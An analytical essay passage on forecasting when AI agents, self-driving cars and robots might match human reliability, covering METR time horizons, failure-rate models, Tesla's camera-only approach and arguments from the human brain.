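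Extending the trend is riskier. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the data up to early 2026, and all four fit about equally well. Their forecasts differed: steady exponential growth reached month-long tasks in September 2028, accelerating growth reached them in November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reached them.

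### From half the time to 99 times in 100

A system that succeeds half the time has none of the nines that this comparison with people is about. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

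S(t) = e^(−ht)

where h is the failure rate per minute. Setting S to 0.5 gives a half-life of ln(2)/h, like that of a radioactive atom. Setting it to any other success rate p and dividing gives

horizon at p = horizon at 50% × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A model's 80% horizon is 0.322 times as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore manage tasks of about 8.7 hours at 80% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%.

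METR also calculates 80% horizons, so the formula can be checked against them. The GPT-5 figures below come from METR's report, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are METR's first estimates, from December 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon by METR's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
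| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The formula overestimated the 80% horizon for all three models, and by more for each newer one. A METR researcher later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, apparently for Claude Opus 4.5, which is closer to the formula's estimate but still below it. If today's best models have the same ratios between their horizons as these three, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon between 2.5 and 7 hours, not the 8.7 hours the formula gives.

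Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task continues. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the exponent:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, and most were near 0.6. Converting between horizons therefore means raising the constant-rate multiplier to the power 1/k, which makes the tasks that models can complete reliably much shorter.

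| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

The 4.1-hour horizon at 80% fits METR's own ratios better. The bottom rows are much less reliable. METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but in Ord's example it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group publishes no 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

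An agent's failure rate can fall without the agent becoming more reliable as it works. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and if an agent usually fails the hard ones, the longer tasks it finishes will tend to be ones that suit it. METR's results for GPT-5 are consistent with this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

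People's success rates fall off even more slowly on long tasks, with a k of about 0.37. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's first essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so it understates the contrast. The slower decline may mean that people recover better from mistakes, or only that the sample mixed stronger and weaker programmers. The human curve also becomes implausible when extended to very short tasks. It implies that someone with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks lasting one second.

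If horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months, adding a nine of reliability on tasks of a given length (going from 90% to 99%, for example) takes about 12 months with a constant failure rate and 20 months with k at 0.6. METR expects the same pace at higher success rates because its 50% and 80% trends have been similar. Agents would then do hour-long software tasks at 99% in spring 2027 with a constant failure rate, or in summer 2028 with k at 0.6. Both dates are close, but they depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

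### Work that a computer can't mark

METR measured its trend on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it may not extend to other work. In these fields, reinforcement learning seems to have contributed more to progress than model size.

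An older result separates the effect of the method from the effect of the computation a model spends on its answer. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 74% on one attempt and 83% when it took a vote among 64 attempts. Training and longer reasoning together cut the failure rate from 88% to 26%. Voting used 64 times the computation but cut the failure rate only to 17%, which implies an exponent of about 0.1 relating the reduction in failures to computation.

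Models do worse where success is harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

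OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one area. The task length at which they succeeded nearly half the time, about three hours, is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

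Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger at 80% reliability. He puts the September frontier at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which he says is 133 times what OpenAI found internally. That implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of capability. Using the 2.5 to 7 hours estimated above, the gap is about 12 to 35 times. Some of the company's requests may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The remaining gap is large enough that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of an office task an agent can be trusted to do unsupervised.

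The differences between fields are wider still. METR (2026) notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes Tesla's driver-assistance software, whose horizon grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year. If failures come at a constant rate per mile, each added nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years at that pace. Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years at Tesla would be at least about twice as fast, though he was estimating from memory and METR used rough public data.

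### More driving and more robot data

In 2025 Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained a family of models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving. Each model predicted where the nearby cars and people would go and planned a path for its own car. Error fell as a power law in computation, as it does for language models. The larger models also did better in simulation, where a model's own choices affect what happens next and a small misjudgement can grow. The best use of extra computation was to increase both model size and data, with size growing about one and a half times as fast. A small model could compete with a larger one by generating many possible futures and grouping them, but only up to a point.

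The study is good evidence that driving models still benefit from scale, but it measured prediction and simulated driving, not crashes. An event that happens once in 100,000 hours would appear about five times in the training data, and a model could handle it badly with almost no effect on its average error. Waymo would need 500 million hours of ordinary driving to collect 5,000 examples. A simulator can produce them much more cheaply, if engineers have thought of the event and can simulate it faithfully. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses while the fleet's mileage more than doubled, so more miles alone did not remove that failure.

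For robots, variety in the training data has mattered more than volume. In a study presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the trained robots over 15,000 times. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of rooms and objects in the training data. After a modest number of demonstrations in each room, recording more there made little difference. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

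That took impressively little effort, but it reached only 90% reliability, and with 32 rooms. If the failure rate fell inversely with the square root of the number of rooms, 99% would take 3,200 rooms and 99.9% would take 320,000. Adding variety may also stop helping before then. When Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 100 places, the robot did about as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. More homes can't be the main remedy at that point, because the robot would still fail about as often in a home it had trained in.

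The robotics company Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had trained models on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects. Prediction error again followed a power law in the amount of data. One-billion-parameter models stopped improving as data was added, while those with seven billion or more kept improving, so the benefits of data and size depended on each other. As in driving, the law describes error in predicting the next movement, and nobody has shown how that error relates to the rate of failures such as dropped cups.

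### Larger models on physical tests

On tests of physical understanding, increasing a model's size has sometimes made almost no difference. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested three families of vision-language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 78 billion parameters, on whether they could tell if simulated videos were physically plausible. Guessing would score 50%. On a benchmark called GRASP, where people score about 80%, the largest models stayed below 54%. On IntPhys 2, the best model reached 52%, and one model did slightly worse with 78 billion parameters than with eight billion.

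The models could answer simpler questions about what a video showed. One of the largest averaged 99.7% on the colours, shapes and movements in GRASP's basic videos. Ballout and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal signals. On GRASP's physics videos, the part that processes images often held enough information to tell plausible events from implausible ones, but the language part made poor use of it. They conclude that the main weakness is the connection between the image and language parts. This doesn't explain the IntPhys 2 results, where the classifiers did no better than chance on the signals from either part.

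The test of model size was also narrow. In two of the three families, the bigger versions have a bigger language part but the same image part, so the added size mostly improved the ability to talk about a scene. The models received only one frame per second, which can miss the moment when a ball passes through a wall. They are also old, and newer models have since caught up with people on SimpleBench's written puzzles. The result is good evidence that enlarging the language part did not give these models an understanding of physics, but it is weak evidence about what larger video models would learn.

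Training method explains more of the differences on such tests. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, and even a version with 115 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the largest models above, scored above 85% on the first IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 learned from about ten times as many videos but scored only 56% on the held-out videos of the harder IntPhys 2, compared with 55% for V-JEPA. A power law fitted to scores this close to the guessing rate would be meaningless, because a small rise may be noise or the start of a steep improvement.

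### A limit that turned out to be the test's

Research on altered images shows how easily people can misread an error floor, the level at which scaling stops reducing errors. An attacker changes each pixel of a picture by an amount too small for most people to notice, and a classifier that was right about the original gets the altered version wrong. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to classifiers trained to resist these attacks. Their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, while accuracy on the unaltered images is close to 100%. They varied model size, the amount of data and the quality of computer-generated training images. All three helped, but the fitted curve levelled off at about 90% accuracy on attacked images.

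The limit near 90% came mostly from the test rather than from neural networks. When the team showed people the images that had fooled their best model, human accuracy was also near 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The gap between 74% and 90% was real, however, and the team judged it impractical to close by scale alone.

Later attempts to get around the problem have had mixed success. A 2024 defence that combined many views of each image had seemed about as robust without any special training, but within months other researchers designed an attack that cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 4%. In January 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving reasoning models more time to think made many kinds of attack fail more often, in some cases almost always, without any training against the attacks. The extra time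 helped less when the rule the model was meant to follow was ambiguous. In October 2025 a group including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini broke 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting each attack to the defence. Because attackers can adapt, a system's past failure rate may be a poor guide to how well it will resist the next attack.

### A trend that would justify a forecast

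A trend supports a forecast about whether AI systems will match human reliability only if it measures failures on the job in question, at success rates near the human standard. Accuracy on a general benchmark meets neither condition, and even on office tasks, agents' reliability has risen more slowly than their accuracy from release to release. For a self-driving car, the right measure would be injury crashes per million miles for each software version on the same streets, with separate counts for hazards such as school buses. For a robot that handles parts, it would be wrong or dropped parts that went unnoticed per 1,000 handled, in places where it had not trained.

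The trend should also have predicted something already, and METR's has to a degree. METR reported a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025. Starting from 59 minutes in March 2025, that rate gives about seven hours for November 2026, far below the 27 hours that models reached. The four-month doubling time that METR suspected for 2024 gives 31 hours, which is close, although the set of tasks has changed. That record justifies forecasting checkable software work at 50% reliability for the next year or so. No comparable series exists for driving or handling objects at 99.9% reliability or higher, and Waymo's three serious crashes are too few to show whether its cars are improving.

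Even with the right measure, forecasting takes a great many trials. Suppose three yearly versions of a robot get 4%, 2.2% and 1.3% of parts wrong. If failures keep falling by the same proportion, the next version will get 0.74% wrong, and the robot will fall below one error in 1,000 in about five years. But the three figures also fit a curve that levels off at 0.4%. On that curve, the next version will get 0.85% wrong, and no later version will match a worker who makes one error in 1,000. Telling 0.74% from 0.85% takes roughly 50,000 parts. At 30 seconds each, one robot would need about 17 days of continuous work. A factory could easily arrange that, and the results would help a forecaster more than another year of benchmark scores.

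## Deciding what human reliability proves about machines

A trend can show how fast machines are improving, but not whether they could ever be as reliable as people. The usual argument that they could is that human brains already do such work reliably, which is an existence proof. This argument has weak, middle and strong forms. People often defend the weak form and then draw a conclusion that only the strong form supports.

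### From brains to trained networks

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. People use them to do these tasks with very few serious failures.
3. So some physical system can do these tasks that reliably (the weak form).
4. An artificial neural network can do whatever the brain does that makes people reliable.
5. So some artificial neural network can be that reliable (the middle form).
6. Training of today's kind will find such a network, using data and computation that developers can get.
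7. So networks of today's kind, trained in today's way, will become that reliable (the strong form).

Few AI researchers would dispute the weak form. In 2017 Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind called the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". René Descartes disputed it because he thought the mind wasn't physical. One of his reasons concerned reliability. He argued in 1637 that a machine would need a separate part for each kind of situation, and that no machine could have enough parts to cope with everything in life. That argument is much weaker now because a neural network uses many of the same parameters in every situation.

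The middle form also requires that artificial units can stand in for neurons. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an unusually precise argument for this in a 2014 talk. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so in a tenth of a second a signal can pass through only about ten neurons in a row. People can recognise an object in about that time. Sutskever concluded that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

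His calculation treats a neuron as equal to one artificial unit, which favors machines. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to closely imitate a single neuron from the cortex. At that rate, ten neurons in a row would take 50 to 80 layers, but GPT-3 already had 96 in 2020. A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only quick perception, and a driver judging whether a flooded road is passable thinks for longer than a tenth of a second.

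Brains and artificial networks also differ in design. *The storage capacity of a directed graph and nodewise autonomous, ubiquitous learning* points out that each brain cell adjusts itself using only signals from the cells it connects to, and concludes that artificial networks "do not bear much resemblance" to biological ones. But different designs can produce the same behaviour. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as anyone wants over a limited range of inputs.

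John Searle and Roger Penrose both accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer can do everything it does. Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. The program in his thought experiment still answers every question correctly, so his argument doesn't limit how reliable a machine can be. Penrose argued in 1989 that the brain does something no computer can calculate. His main evidence was mathematicians' ability to see truths that a fixed set of rules can't prove, which doesn't seem necessary for a task like stopping for a school bus.

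The strong form depends on training. The 1989 theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but as Scorzato (2024) notes in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Sutskever was confident in 2014 that it would, saying that with a big dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Karpathy made a similar claim about driving in 2019, saying Tesla could succeed with enough varied data and "a sufficiently sophisticated neural network". Vance's claim, "I'm sure future AI will get there", is weaker because future AI may work differently. Sutskever has also become more cautious. In 2024 he said that training on ever more text would end because the supply of text had stopped growing.

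Even a sound existence proof may not help anyone build what it proves possible. Around 1949 John Nash proved that whoever moves first in the board game Hex can always win, but his proof doesn't identify any winning moves. The brain is more helpful than Nash's proof because researchers can study it, which is why Hassabis and colleagues brought it up.

### Driving with cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has based a product on the argument. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that people drive with two eyes and a biological neural net, "so it really follows that with a silicon neural net ..." a car should do dramatically better. He made a stronger claim in 2021, when, according to Contrary Research, he called cameras and silicon networks the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving". Human driving can't support that claim, because it shows at most that vision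 is enough. Other sensors might still make the job easier.

Musk and Karpathy had other reasons too. Karpathy argued that road signs and traffic lights are "designed for human visual consumption", so a car has to master vision anyway. Cameras were also much cheaper. Miller estimates that in 2019 Tesla's equipment added about $2,000 to a car, while a Waymo may have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers. Much of that difference came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and has since become far cheaper.

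*tesla all in for computer vision* reports that Musk also asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects somebody. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, both will miss about one in 2,000, so adding the second sensor only halves the misses. The car will also brake for both sensors' false alarms, roughly twice as many as with one sensor. The value of a second sensor therefore depends on how often the two fail together and how dangerous needless braking is.

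The comparison with human eyes also has weaknesses. Miller points out that people hear sirens and feel a loss of grip, and that human eyes work better than cameras in the dark. Hearing can't be essential, since deaf people drive legally in the United States. Poor light is a more serious problem, because a network can't use information that its cameras don't capture.

The best-documented evidence against cameras alone comes from Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that drives while a person supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that its cameras had poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.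 NHTSA's investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" and asked whether Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" was accurate.

We can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing the miles driven in such conditions, and a fair comparison would also need the human rate in the same glare and fog. But the crashes do show a failure that a careful driver, who notices being dazzled by the sun and slows down, would avoid. Better software might make a car do the same without a new sensor, so the crashes are stronger evidence against the version of FSD in use at the time than against cameras. Miller also cites fatal crashes in 2016 and 2019, when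 Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect white lorries against a bright sky. Tesla only began to abandon radar in 2021, so those earlier crashes aren't evidence against using cameras alone.

Tesla claimed in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that this proved cameras were enough (Longport, *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*).

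Tesla's 380,000 miles are too few to prove that its cars are as safe as the average driver. In the cities where Waymo operates, average drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.4 over that distance. If the same rate applied to Tesla's routes, a car exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 24% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Even assuming "notable" includes every injury, by the rule of three a clean record rules out only a rate more than about twice the human one.

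Later reports are less favourable but also hard to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its purpose-built robotaxi. Without the mileage and the causes, nobody can tell whether that is a lot. NHTSA is also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Even if the accusation is true, the cameras may not be at fault, since a car can read a sign correctly and still speed.

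Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, finds in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have risen faster than miles driven for both FSD and the robotaxis. Motorhead connects this with a rise in city driving from 36% to 42% of miles. But crashes with airbag deployments rose 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere, so the extra city driving probably explains little of the increase.

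Comparing Tesla with Waymo can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their maps, territory and software. A robotaxi from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, suggests a better test. Miller explains that it runs two systems side by side, one with only cameras and one with only lidar and radar, and that each is meant to drive safely alone. Engineers could record how often each system misses a hazard on the same road in the same weather.

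A machine doesn't have to become reliable in the way people do. Birds showed that heavy bodies can fly, but the aircraft that succeeded had propellers and fixed wings, not flapping ones. Waymo's robotaxis use lidar, radar and detailed maps that no human driver has, and they crash less often than people on the streets where they operate. For those streets, Waymo's record is better evidence than the human brain that a machine can drive reliably, because it doesn't require assuming that a machine can do what neurons do. The record doesn't show that cameras alone would be enough, or that the software could work without remote staff.

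### What evolution and childhood supply

Learner drivers under 18 in California must complete 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 mph. By 2019, according to Miller, Tesla had data from more than a billion miles of driving with Autopilot. If only driving practice mattered, Tesla's software should have been far ahead of any teenager. But a 16-year-old has also spent roughly 80,000 waking hours seeing and handling things, with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The human example may therefore prove only that evolution, childhood and driving lessons together produce a reliable driver.

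One reply is that evolution can't have passed on much detail. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can store two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes can't specify those connections one by one, so the brain must build most of them by general rules and adjust them through experience.

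The reply is right about the amount of information but doesn't show that the information would be easy to find. A short set of rules for growing a brain could be extremely hard to discover, and evolution selected among variations in an enormous number of animals. Developers can partly substitute for childhood by training a network on general video and text before it learns to drive. Whether that is enough depends on which human features matter for reliability, and the evidence on those is still mixed.

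### Perfect programs that disagree

Stoop (2021), in *Note on the Reliability of Biological vs. Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial systems handle the unexpected badly because they learned from too narrow a range of experience. He evolved programs to make a simulated robot follow the walls of a labyrinth. The computer started with random combinations of logical operations such as AND and NOT, scored each program by how much of the wall the robot visited, and combined and mutated the better ones. Several of the resulting programs followed the walls perfectly from any starting point.

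Stoop then compared the programs on all 4,096 combinations of their 12 true-or-false inputs. Two of the perfect programs disagreed on 1,216 of them, or 30%. A third disagreed with each of those two on more than 2,000, about as many as expected by chance. The labyrinth had tested only some of the combinations, so nothing had led the programs to behave sensibly on the rest.

Stoop argues that animals evolved in surroundings that kept changing but always obeyed the same laws of physics, and that traces of this history in their genes make their responses to new situations better than arbitrary. He also evolved networks to compute simple logical functions, penalizing size to find the smallest ones. He thinks a system that small has no resources for anything outside its task, so a system must be larger than its usual job requires to cope with surprises.

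Stoop's experiment shows that perfect performance in one setting may tell us nothing about performance in another, but it is weaker evidence about modern networks. The wall-followers were short logical programs, and some of the combinations on which they disagreed may never occur in a real room. Modern networks learn from far more varied data, and their behaviour on new material isn't arbitrary in this way. For example, separately trained versions of V-JEPA 2's readout shared most of their mistakes on Physion, which suggests that training had pushed them towards similar rules, though not always correct ones. Stoop allows that engineers may be able to build something like evolution's varied experience into their methods.

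Scorzato argues more generally that infinitely many models fit whatever data a system has learned from but disagree about the next case. This applies to brains too, so it can't by itself show that people generalise better than machines.

### Tasks built around people

Commenters on Vance's post objected that the comparison favours people, because dangerous tasks tend to survive only if people can do them safely. Designers also adjust the surviving tasks to fit human limits. American road engineers, for example, allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react. A car at 60 mph covers 220 feet in that time, so engineers design curves and hills to let drivers see at least that far plus their braking distance. They don't make similar allowances for machine errors, such as mistaking a shadow for a wall.

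The adjustments don't always favour people, though. A car that reacts in half a second can use the rest of the 2.5 seconds for braking, and because roads are designed for vision, as Karpathy points out, they also suit any machine with good cameras. The bias also reverses when designers build a task around machines. A supermarket scanner reads barcodes far more reliably than any cashier could, but this doesn't prove that scanners are better at seeing in general.

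The objection changes little for someone deciding whether to use a machine, because the machine has to do the job as it exists unless somebody pays to redesign it. It matters more to the existence-proof argument, because human performance shows how reliable a brain is in surroundings that suit it, with safeguards that catch its mistakes. A machine can use most of the same surroundings, so the weak form of the argument still holds. But the size of the reliability gap between people and machines is a poor measure of how far neural networks fall short of brains.

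### When failure is evidence

The argument that neural networks will never be reliable enough because they have failed for years assumes that they would have succeeded by now if they could. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. The best entrant got stuck after 7.4 miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The vehicles already had most of the sensors in 2004, and Miller attributes the change mainly to better ways of combining them.

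Several predictions that machines would fail at such tasks have held up poorly. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote in 2004 that turning left across oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for it. Google's self-driving cars were on Californian streets by 2010, and intersections are now among the places where Waymo most outperforms human drivers. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun could fairly reply that describing the movement correctly isn't the same as predicting it from a camera image, and many models have done much worse at that.

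Other sceptical predictions have held. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would open in a major American city before 2022, even one limited to certain weather and hours. Waymo opened one in 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix, and Cruise didn't start charging for driverless rides in San Francisco until June 2022. Brooks predicted a delay, which is easier to get right than a prediction that something will never happen.

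In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, with a single layer of adjustable connections, can't compute certain basic functions. The proof still stands, and it covers every network of that kind. They also suspected that adding layers wouldn't help much, but they based this on what people had managed to build by then, and they were wrong.

These examples are a poor sample, because people remember spectacular mistakes better than sensible doubts. They can't show how often sceptics are right, so it helps to calculate how much a failure should count:

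odds of impossible after a failure = odds before × (chance of failure if impossible / chance of failure if possible)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a task is impossible for neural networks, and that if it is possible, researchers have a 10% chance of solving it each year. Each year without success multiplies the odds that the task is impossible by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After ten such years, the probability that it is impossible has risen to only 24%, and a single success would reduce it to zero.

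Missed deadlines are weaker evidence still, because they may show only that the forecaster was too hopeful. Musk's record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it is little evidence of what cameras can do. He predicted full autonomy by the end of 2021. In July 2025 he said Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to about half the American population by the end of that year, but the company was still far short of that the following June, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). In 2019 he also predicted that other carmakers would give up lidar, according to *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019). Yet AutoX, a Chinese company that had started with cameras, had already added lidar, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree*.

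A failure is a stronger reason for doubt if it persists after engineers remove its suspected cause. For example, tiny changes to an image can still cause neural networks to make errors, despite larger models, more data and many defences. That is a better reason for doubt than a missed deadline, though it applies only to the methods researchers have tried.
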